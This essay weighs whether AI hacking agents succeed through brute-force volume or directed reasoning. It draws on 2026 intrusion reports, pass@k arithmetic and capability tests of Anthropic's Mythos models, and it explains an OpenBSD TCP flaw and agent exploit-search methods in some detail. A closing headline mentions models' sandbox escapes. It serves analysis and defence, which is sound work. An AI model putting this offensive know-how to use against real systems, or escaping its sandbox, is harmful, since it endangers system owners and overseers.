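# Brute-force search or directed intelligence: what explains AI agents' success at hacking

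## What hacking agents do, and what "brute force" and "directed" mean

A hacking agent is a language model that tries to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It runs in a loop, using software tools and choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. Both defenders and attackers used such agents in 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Firefox's developers fixed 271 security bugs in a single release after an Anthropic model identified them. Justin Elze's November 2026 essay for the security firm TrustedSec, *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, cites a Google and Mandiant report that documented agent frameworks in real intrusions.

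People agree more about these successes than about their cause. One explanation is that agents succeed through volume, by making cheap, nonstop attempts with techniques that professionals already know. A rival explanation is that agents direct their attacks, working out how a particular target behaves and choosing their moves based on what they learn.

### The tasks

Most of the work consists of finding a flaw in code, turning a known flaw into a working attack, or moving through a network.

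A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hunt for zero-days in the Firefox browser. Over two weeks, the model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. In total, the team scanned nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 separate reports.

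An exploit is a working way to abuse a vulnerability, and writing one can be much harder than finding the flaw. Ben Asher and colleagues gave the same model the flaws they had reported and asked it for attacks that could read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000, and both successes were in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, got far more exploits from models of the same period on an easier target. Agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote over 40 exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and GPT-5.2 solved all six of his scenarios. QuickJS has at most about a tenth as much code as a browser's interpreter. The contrast helps show how much the target matters, but newer models have since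 replaced all of these, so it doesn't measure what agents can do today.

Moving through a network is a different problem from developing an exploit. An intruder who has reached one machine must collect access rights, reach other machines and avoid eviction. Heelan points out that an agent can develop an exploit offline, on its own copy of the software, but must do at least part of its search for a route through a network inside the real network. A single wrong action there can alert the defenders and end the operation. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, separates research on exploit development from research on penetration testing (attacking a system to assess its security), though it notes that much exploit work takes place within penetration tests.

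### The agent loop

Agents follow the same basic procedure in all of these tasks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains it for OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives instructions and replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

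Anthropic's developer documentation gives a harmless example in which a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and the tests. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix and stops. The programmer can also set a budget, which limits the number of turns or the money spent. A limit of two turns would have ended this job before the edit.

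In this example, the first run of the tests gave the model information about what was wrong, and the last run showed that the work was done. A signal that the work is done is a success check, and hacking has many natural ones, such as a program crashing, a login working or a protected file opening. In a capture-the-flag task, a common hacking exercise, the organisers hide a piece of text called the flag, and retrieving it solves the task.

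A single attempt by an agent can include many tries. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. If it runs out of turns, the outer loop clears its memory and starts a new attempt. Success "at the first attempt" therefore doesn't show how much trial and error that attempt contained. In Heelan's hardest scenario, one successful run lasted just over three hours and used 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

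### Two explanations and a third candidate

Brute-force search means trying many options with little or no knowledge of which are likely to work. Directed search means choosing what to try from a model of the target, and revising that model as results come in. The disagreement is over how much success depends on the number of tries and how much on choosing them well, both of which researchers can vary. If the number of tries matters most, an agent allowed fewer tries should lose most of its successes, and one that chooses poorly should catch up with a better one when given enough tries. If choosing well matters most, an agent should still succeed with few tries, but succeed less often when it loses its information about the target.

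Brute force and directed search are the ends of a scale, and very little sits at either end. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, held that human problem solving, from the clumsiest to the most insightful, consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Even in the volume camp, Elze's "volume of fire" involves some direction, because it includes follow-up requests that change with earlier results as well as the number and breadth of an agent's attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarising an essay by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, credits the agents' skill to a combination of built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

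PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the roles of brute force and directed intelligence can be separated. Eddie Zhang had several AI systems look for an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Frontier models found it inconsistently. A local model found it every time because a simple harness took it through the code file by file, using 120 million tokens. Almost every model identified the flaw once the review reached the relevant file. Exhaustive coverage therefore brought the model to the right file, where it still had to recognize the flaw.

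Simon traced selectivity to two sources, feedback from the environment and previous experience. The third candidate, recall, is the extreme case of previous experience, in which an agent solves a task from remembered or looked-up solutions instead of working it out on the target. Ben Asher and colleagues moved on to new Firefox flaws because the old ones, which their model reproduced so well, might have been in its training data. An agent that recalls the answer looks well directed because it needs few tries, even though it hasn't reasoned its way to the answer.

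### What repeated attempts buy

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.02) has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). An agent with p = 0.87 has the same chance of success in a single attempt. The first agent needs 50 attempts per success on average and the second needs 1.15, but reporting only that an agent "solved the task" omits this difference.

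Real agents often fall in between. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint study with the security company Wiz, tested models from 2025 on ten exercises. On three of them, the models found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs, and the testers judged that four or five runs would probably be enough to find it. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an 83% chance of finding the flag at least once in five runs at the bottom of that range and a 99% chance at the top.

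Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of runs. Wei and colleagues use a standard method, which takes every possible group of k runs from the batch and counts the share with at least one success. If 3 of 12 runs succeed, about 75% of the groups of four contain a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 75%. Testers choose k. Wei and colleagues report that the safety documents released with the models used k = 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and k = 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice can change how models rank. In *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can repair flaws rather than exploit them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points with one attempt but leads it, 73.6% to 72.8%, with four.

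The formula also applies to one task at a time, and tasks differ in difficulty. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran a general coding agent twice through 104 web hacking tasks, planting new random flags so that memorised ones would be useless. The agent solved 70 tasks on each pass. If it had a 67% chance of solving every task, it should have solved about 93 at least once and 47 both times. It actually solved 81 at least once and 59 both times. The agent evidently solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so a second pass helps only with tasks it solves some of the time.

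A benchmark's pass@k is thus an average over tasks with different values of p, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k on any one task. The average of that chance across a benchmark can shrink far more slowly, as a power of k, if enough tasks have a p close to zero.

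This arithmetic assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In the experiments of *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples kept rising past 95%, but automatic methods of picking out the correct answer stopped improving at around 100 samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reviews earlier work on programming tasks in which faulty tests also limited what resampling could achieve, because some wrong programs passed them. In that work, the best number of attempts was often small.

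Hacking suits repeated attempts because there is usually a good way to check whether an attempt worked. Wei and colleagues call these checks perfect, which is fair when the goal is to retrieve a flag but overstated for many other tasks. Irregular found that agents without a flag to retrieve reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings. In Mozilla's early experiments, models only read the code, and false alarms made the method impractical. That changed when harnesses let the model build and run a test case for each suspected bug, which filtered out the ones it could not reproduce.

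Attempts must also be repeatable. An agent with its own copy of a program can reset it and try again as often as the budget allows. But a live login page may lock the account after a few failures, so the next attempt does not start from the same position. Wei and colleagues set k = 1 for targets of this kind.

### What feedback buys

Many attacks need a chain of correct steps. A chain might have 8 steps with 20 options at each, only one of which is right. An attacker who must guess the whole chain before learning anything faces 20^8 combinations, about 26 billion, and will try about half of them on average. If the attacker can instead check for success after every step, and never repeats an option, each step takes 10.5 tries on average and the whole chain takes 8 × 10.5 = 84.

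Simon made the same point with a safe. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, about five hundred tries are enough.

Neither the attacker who needs 84 tries nor the one who needs billions knows which options are more likely to be right. The first needs fewer tries only because of the target's feedback. Since feedback alone can shorten an unguided search this much, a short path to success is not by itself evidence of direction. To judge whether a search was directed, one also has to know how much the target revealed along the way.

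Knowledge can reduce the number of tries in a similar way. If an attacker understands the target well enough to narrow each step from 20 options to 2, the whole chain has only 256 combinations, even with no check before the end. With a check after every step, it takes 12 tries on average. One way to place an agent on the scale is by its effective branching factor, which is the number of equally likely options per step at which blind search would take as many actions as the agent used.

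Real targets are messier than a row of dials. The right option at one step may depend on an earlier choice, and a dead end can look like progress. Some feedback is also useful only to an agent that already knows how to interpret it. In one of Irregular's exercises, an agent identified the software behind a website from the layout of an ordinary error page and the format of its timestamp, and went on to solve the task in six steps. Any visitor could read the page, but recognizing the software required knowing what such pages look like. Some of the help that the simple model counts as coming from the target may really come from the agent's knowledge.

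### Why the answer matters

If volume explains most of the success, the next targets to be hacked should be those that attackers can copy, reset and check automatically, and the price of an attack should follow the price of tokens. Heelan expects something similar for exploit development, with token supply rather than the number of skilled staff limiting what a group can do. If direction explains more, better models should also help agents break into live networks, where tries are few and mistakes have serious consequences. The distinction may not matter much to the victim of a cheap attack. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents need to excel at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful. But the distinction matters a good deal for defence, because a system that blocks a source after 20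 failed tries would usually stop an attacker who needs 84 but seldom one who needs 12. Elze observes that organisations have long relied on attackers not bothering to study their obscure systems, which was never a real control, and he wants them to limit automated testing.

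## The case that volume and persistence explain the success

The case for volume starts with neglected systems. TrustedSec's Justin Elze points out that many organisations have custom applications, old interfaces and forgotten web addresses on the open internet that have had occasional scans at most, without anyone spending hours following up every unusual response. In Elze's view, the safety of these systems depended on "an economic assumption that nobody would spend the time". An exploit for a popular product works against thousands of targets, while what an attacker learns from studying one company's custom application is useful mostly at that company.

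Agents make that time easy to supply, which makes Elze's "volume of fire" practical. His main example is ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that coordinates several agents and that attackers have adopted. He finds very little new in the traffic such frameworks produce, because they run the same programs that testers have long used to list a target's machines and check them for known flaws. The difference is that after the scan, an agent follows up the leads itself, whereas a scanner would leave its results for a person to read.

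### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Most organisations have an ordinary weakness somewhere, such as a reused password or a forgotten key.
2. Known techniques are enough to exploit it.
3. An attempt costs the attacker very little.
4. A success check tells the attacker when an attempt has worked.

If all four hold, an attacker who makes enough attempts will get in somewhere, without needing an original idea.

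Ordinary weaknesses, known techniques and ways to check whether an attack worked all existed long before agents did, so they can't explain why attacks have increased. The explanation must be the low cost of an attempt. Yet scanners have made crude attempts almost free for many years, and many neglected systems still weren't breached. Agents have made it cheap to follow up a lead, and the argument works only if an "attempt" includes that follow-up.

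A rise in the number of break-ins would fit both explanations, because each implies that break-ins have become cheaper. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. Suppose a human tester spends $500 of working time on each lead and one lead in 100 succeeds. A success then costs $50,000 on average. On the volume view, agents lower c. An agent whose leads succeed no more often than the tester's, but cost $5 each, brings the cost of a success down to $500. On the directed view, agents raise p. An agent that still costs $500 per lead, but chooses so well that every lead succeeds, also brings the cost down to $500.

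The difference between brute-force search and directed intelligence shows up when a target allows few attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent with five attempts gets in about 5% of the time, however little each attempt costs.

### Evidence from intrusions in 2026

Most reports of real intrusions from 2026 fit the volume view. One of the clearest examples is AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group with little skill broke into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the devices. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on those that required only a password. The attacker also used commercial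 AI services to write many of the scripts and to draw up attack plans that included expected success rates.

The same attacker did badly against harder targets. The attacker's own notes, which investigators found on a publicly accessible server, record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports. Amazon judged that the attacker could not debug a failed exploit or improvise when the standard approach failed, and usually moved on to easier targets. The attacker tried many targets but did not persist much with any one of them. The case shows that known techniques and a long list of targets can be enough to breach devices, but it is weaker evidence about agents because a person was running the operation with AI help, and some of the failure to adapt may have been the person's. The success rate is also unknown, because Amazon gives the number of devices breached but not the number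 attempted.

By the autumn, attackers were using agent frameworks directly. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October with its incident-response arm Mandiant, documents several of these frameworks in intrusion investigations. Elze cites two of its ARTEX examples and remarks that an intrusion can be both successful and noisy. In one, the framework rapidly probed what it had permission to do in Amazon's cloud. In the other, it generated hundreds of logged events while trying to run commands on a web server.

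Microsoft's findings are similar. Its *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), dated 6 November, describes Storm-3358, a criminal group that began using ARTEX against financial firms in October. According to Elze's summary, the group paired ARTEX with conventional scanners and exploited familiar flaws, such as a server that accepts uploads from anyone. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed application credentials. Even the state-backed groups named in Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) used the framework to "accelerate their existing workflows", which included mapping networks and attacking passwords.

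The importance of breadth is clearest in a campaign that McCarthy and Ramati (2026) investigated for the cloud security company Wiz and described in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*. With varying confidence, they tied one operator to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen credentials, looked for open storage, abused sign-up and password-reset pages, and probed the services that manage logins. Almost every request came from a different internet address, and the operator used more than 220 against a single target, so blocking them one by one would have done little.

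An attacker who tries four routes into each of twelve organisations makes 48 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of working (an invented figure), the attacker has about a 77% chance of getting into at least one organisation, but only about an 11% chance of getting into any particular one. Volume therefore explains how an attacker finds a victim much better than it explains how an attacker breaches a chosen target.

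Volume alone is a weaker explanation for what happened after a successful entry. In one case that McCarthy and Ramati describe, stolen credentials gave access to private code repositories, and the attack moved from there into the victim's build system and then its cloud. In parallel, the operator used one service account to reach others until it controlled a whole cluster of machines. Each step depended on something found in an earlier one. Defenders of the volume view can answer that the steps were standard and that each gave a clear sign of success, which keeps the number of tries small, as with Simon's clicking safe. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on feedback and prior knowledge as well as volume.

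Counts of actions can also mislead. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion in which a different framework sent 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. No model could read each reply before choosing the next request at that speed, so an ordinary script presumably sent them as a batch. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds, which is enough time for a model to read each result and choose the next command. Both intrusions were noisy, but a model could have directed much of the second.

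Speed also helps attackers because it leaves defenders less time to react. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, often through trust that the organisation had already granted. Google's investigators found that another attacker took thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), playbooks written in advance drove the scanning and harvesting, while the agents did their own troubleshooting. The playbooks fit the volume view because a person had already made many of the choices, but the agents' troubleshooting fits it less well.

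### Familiar weaknesses and what they prove

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the official body that has come closest to endorsing the volume view. It published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November, after a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. As Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools provide no new capability. It found that the agent frameworks work faster than human attackers without them, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. It added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

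This strongly supports the premises about ordinary weaknesses and known techniques, but it doesn't settle how the agents search. Skilled human testers also rely mostly on known techniques, and much of their skill lies in picking the right one for the system at hand, so a familiar attack can still be well directed. The NCSC also credited the frameworks with learning instantly from their failures, which helps them choose their attacks as well as work faster.

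Defenders notice noisy attacks more easily than quiet ones, so the incidents they investigate probably make agents look noisier than they are. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might prioritize stealth. If a stealthy framework succeeded with far fewer attempts, volume would be a poor explanation of its success.

One week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the hardest cyber range, or simulated network, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the range contained no planted flaw. The NCSC's two statements are compatible, because the November one describes what attackers were doing, often with cheap open models, while the December one describes what frontier models could do in a test. But the claim that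 agents only exploit old weaknesses faster may soon stop being true. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has already seen a framework turn flaws into working attacks by itself in real intrusions.

### Exploit writing and the supply of tokens

The most ambitious argument for the volume view concerns writing exploits, which, unlike guessing passwords, has traditionally taken a lot of skill. Heelan makes this argument in a January 2026 essay, where he uses "industrialisation" to mean a future in which token supply limits exploit development.

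*The Industrialisation of Intrusion*, a part of that essay, sets two conditions for industrialisation. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help in an environment with suitable tools, and there must be a quick, automatic way to verify a solution. Exploit development often meets both, because an agent can work offline and a program can test the result.

Heelan's experiment with the QuickJS interpreter met these conditions by design. He gave agents an unknown flaw, so they could not copy a published exploit. *The coming industrialisation of exploit generation with LLMs* (2026) describes how he made the task harder by switching on standard defences, including randomised memory addresses and a sandbox that restricts what a program can do. Some scenarios left the starting state of the program's memory unknown, and some ruled out exploits that relied on fixed memory positions.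 The goals ranged from writing a file to opening a connection to an outside server. QuickJS could not normally make such a connection, so a successful one proved that the exploit had worked.

GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, while Opus 4.5 solved four. ChatBotKit's *When Exploit Generation Becomes a Commodity* puts the computing cost of exploiting the flaw at roughly $50. That is about a fortieth of what each working Firefox exploit cost Ben Asher and colleagues, although the figures aren't strictly comparable. Heelan released his code and a technical write-up, and heise's *AI and Security* contrasts this openness with reports of AI attacks that readers must take on trust.

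The result supports the volume view in one important respect, because some defences work mainly by making an exploit tedious to write, and tedium does little to stop an agent. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* argues that such defences become useless once an agent can improve an exploit bit by bit on its own. An agent can keep trying variations for as long as someone pays for its tokens, whereas a human expert might give up after a week of failures.

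However, Heelan writes that extra tokens cover more of the possible solutions only if the model has some baseline ability to process information, react to it and make sensible decisions. He thought Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had shown that ability in his experiments. In the formula for repeated attempts, if p is zero, then 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero for every k, so a model below the baseline gains nothing from a larger budget. The two models also performed differently on the same six scenarios, with one solving two that the other did not. A bigger budget might have closed that gap, but the number of solved scenarios isn't enough to tell.

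Heelan's forecast is about what will limit attackers. If every well-funded group can rent a model above the baseline, the groups will differ mainly in how many tokens they can buy, and tokens will be the bottleneck. But tokens will be worth buying only because the model can make sensible decisions with them. Heelan could therefore be right about industrialisation even if each attack succeeds because of directed reasoning.

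### Whether Elze's concession gives up the case

Elze similarly concedes that a model can improve its hypotheses as evidence comes in. He writes that repeated testing makes an investigation more accurate when the model uses the responses to refine or reject a hypothesis, but not when it repeats the same mistaken assumption. He also thinks that calling these frameworks scanners understates what they can do, though he adds that they can use a large number of tokens on a false positive.

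This does concede that agents search in a directed way, because refining hypotheses from evidence is directed search. Elze also can't treat that refinement as a minor extra. Scanners could already make cheap attempts without it, and an agent that couldn't learn from its results would do little more than a scanner while costing more to run.

His argument still holds as a claim about what has changed. Human intruders could always form a hypothesis about a strange response and drop it when the next response ruled it out, but they could not do this for every forgotten server at every company. Agents can, and this would explain a rise in attacks even if they reasoned no better than an average human tester. Even if each intrusion's success depends on sensible follow-up, the number of intrusions may be growing because that follow-up now costs so little.

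The remaining disagreement is about how good the follow-up has to be. The NCSC's account suggests that ordinary judgement is enough against many current targets, while Amazon's suggests that it fails against well-defended ones. If ordinary judgement is enough, a weaker, cheaper model with a larger budget should be able to break into the same systems. In Eddie Zhang's phpIPAM test, a local model with a simple harness found the flaw more reliably than frontier models did, which fits that prediction. But the model was reading code, where a wrong guess wasted only tokens and alerted nobody.

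## The case that directed reasoning explains the success

The best evidence for directed reasoning also comes from reading code. On this view, extra attempts help an agent, but they don't explain how it can find a flaw that other searchers have missed for decades.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), provides the most detailed support. It describes a month of tests with a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. The team writes that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the model's skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Better reasoning about code favours the directed view, but autonomy is more ambiguous, because an agent that can work for hours without help can also make many more attempts.

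### How the agent searches

The team puts a program and its source code in an isolated container, so the agent has its own copy to experiment on. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. Many agents then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones.

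Each agent is essentially asked to find a vulnerability. It typically reads the code, proposes a possible flaw, and runs the program to check whether the flaw is real. It repeats these steps as needed, sometimes adding code that shows what the program is doing internally. It finishes by either stating that it found nothing or writing a report that includes a demonstration of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. Another agent then reviews the reports and drops those that are valid but trivial.

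The ratings can save many runs. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, 50 of them rated 5, and the only serious flaw is in one of those 50. Agents that start with the top-rated files reach the right one after about 25 runs on average, while agents that pick files at random need about 500. The procedure still has a brute-force element, because the agents keep going down the list. Carlini and colleagues regard this as a strength because it lets them search nearly every important file, including those a person would skip on the assumption that someone had already checked them.

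Most of the flaws they discuss are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these so reliably that Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the earlier Firefox reports. Supporters of the volume view can therefore argue that this reliable check explains much of the agents' success.

That reply is weaker for logic flaws, where the code runs without error but does something its designers never intended. A login page that admits the wrong person doesn't crash, so an agent has to know what a login page is for to notice the problem. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including ways to log in without a password or become an administrator. In principle, this is some of the best evidence for directed reasoning, because the target provides so little feedback. But it is hard to check. The team had no near-perfect test for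 these flaws, and it withheld details of the web application flaws because none of those it had reported had been fixed.

The model also seems to rate the severity of its findings well. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic examined 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

### The OpenBSD flaw

The best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that often runs firewalls and routers. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to deliver data reliably.

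TCP numbers the data it sends, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, meaning the ranges that the other side has not yet confirmed. Each new report can shrink a gap, remove it or add another at the end of the list. To see the flaw, the model had to join three facts about this code:

1. **A missing check.** The code checks that the end of a reported range is plausible, but it doesn't check the start. This is normally harmless. Confirming items −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming items 1 to 10.
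2. **A crash that looks impossible.** If one report removes the only gap in the list and also adds a new one, the code tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. But for both to happen, the start of the range would have to be low enough to cover the old gap and also higher than anything confirmed so far.
3. **Numbers that wrap around.** TCP's numbers go up to about 4.3 billion and then start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD works out which of two numbers comes first by subtracting them, which gives the right answer only if they are less than half a cycle apart. Genuine numbers always are. At about half a cycle, the answer can be wrong, and the same number can count as both "before" the gap and "after" everything confirmed.

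Because the check is missing, an attacker can supply a number that far away. Wraparound then makes the number pass both comparisons, which causes the "impossible" crash.

Simon's faulty safe clicks when a dial reaches the right setting, but the OpenBSD code gives no such sign of partial progress. A strange starting number usually has no visible effect, and the dangerous path stays out of reach until the number falls in the right place. A searcher who only watches for crashes therefore learns almost nothing from getting part of the way. An agent that has read the code can do better, because it can form a hypothesis about which internal value matters and inspect that value to see whether it is getting closer.

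However, Carlini and colleagues' explanation of the finished discovery is not a log of how the model reached it, and the run may have included many wrong guesses. Knowledge of similar bugs probably helped too, since errors with numbers that wrap around are a familiar type. The researchers credit a combination of intelligence, "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and thoroughness that no human could match. The model probably didn't recall this particular flaw, though, because nobody had reported it before.

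### One discovery in a thousand runs

The main objection is that the OpenBSD flaw came from a large batch of runs. Carlini and colleagues ran their procedure on OpenBSD about 1,000 times, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full $20,000, though, overstates the cost of this one flaw, since the batch also produced several dozen other findings. That is roughly one for every 15 to 35 runs, though most were presumably less serious.

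If only one of the 1,000 runs found the flaw, the simplest estimate of p, the chance that a run succeeds, is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a second batch of 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of finding it again. But an estimate based on one success is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval extends from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Even the top of that range is low, so a supporter of the volume view could reasonably conclude that persistence made the discovery possible.

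But the runs were not 1,000 attempts at the same problem. The agents started on different files, and an agent reading the code for a keyboard driver had little chance of finding a flaw in the code for TCP. The overall rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

p = s × q,

where s is the share of runs that start on the right file and q is the chance that such a run recognizes the flaw. If just one of the 1,000 runs started there and it succeeded, then s is 0.1% and the data are compatible with a q close to 100%. If 100 runs started there and 99 of them missed the flaw, then s is 10% and q is only about 1%. Both cases produce one success in 1,000 runs.

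Carlini and colleagues give only the total, so Mythos Preview may have needed to cover many files, may have usually missed the flaw even when looking at it, or both. The first possibility would resemble the phpIPAM test. The batch shows that the model could not reliably find this flaw in one run when pointed at OpenBSD as a whole, but it doesn't show that the successful run was lucky in the way a correct password guess is.

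Large batches of attempts also failed in some cases. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences prevented it from turning any of them into a working remote exploit. There were more attempts than for OpenBSD, but they did not make up for whatever the model lacked.

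### Exploits and a choice between guessing and reasoning

One exploit shows the difference between guessing and reasoning. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the machine. To reach the flaw, the attacker first had to supply a value that depended on the server's identity and the time it had started. An attacker could in principle have tried all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities, but the model found that the server would reveal most of the necessary information to anyone who sent the right request, which left only a few values to try.

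Trying things out also mattered in this case. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code, because a standard defence normally blocks attacks of this type. The attempt to exploit it showed that the defence didn't apply to this code. An outside company had shown that the older model Claude Opus 4.6 could also exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance.

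In the same test on Firefox 147, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Mythos Preview also gained partial control of the processor's state in 29 more attempts. *Firefox 147*, the results summary in the model's system card (the document on capabilities and safety released with it), reports an 84% success rate for Mythos Preview when partial successes are included. Those figures imply about 250 attempts, 72% of which produced a full exploit.

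Two easy flaws account for most of Mythos Preview's full exploits. Without them, its rate of full exploits falls to 4.4%, or about one in 23 attempts, although its rate including partial successes stays at 85%. Opus 4.6 falls to 7.6% including partial successes and to about zero for full exploits. Mythos Preview was clearly better on the same material, but its 181 exploits were mostly repeats of a few achievements. On the harder flaws, an attacker who wanted full control would still need many attempts.

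Critics have also objected to the test itself. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, points out that the test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and used bugs that Opus 4.6 had already found. Carlini and colleagues disclose the missing defences in a footnote. These points undermine any claim that Mythos Preview could break into ordinary copies of Firefox 72% of the time. They weaken the comparison between the models less, because both worked without the sandbox and neither had to find the bugs during the test.

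In a second comparison, Anthropic controls the number of attempts more tightly by running each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. It grades the worst crash the model can cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Higher tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | one at tier 3 |
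| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful at tiers 3 and 4, ten at tier 5 |

Each model had one run per entry point, so Mythos Preview's lead cannot come from more runs. It may have done more work within each run, but the published figures don't show whether it did. The newer model caused a little over twice as many simple crashes and was the only one to reach full control. Turning a crash into control usually takes a plan for what the program's memory should look like at each stage, so better reasoning should matter most at this step.

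In another test, the team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. To get past Linux's defences, it often had to combine flaws, such as using one to learn where something was in memory and another to change it. Recall is a bigger worry here, because the flaws and their fixes were public. In a few cases, the model referred to published exploit instructions. Carlini and colleagues doubt that recall explains the results, because they saw equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

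A single successful exploit can also take a great deal of trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a set of Windows exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. The $2,000 figure is at least 40 times the cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw.

### Newer models

Later models have improved on these results. Anthropic's June system card reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to Anthropic figures cited by FireCompass. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. The company says its November model, Mythos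 5.2, is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

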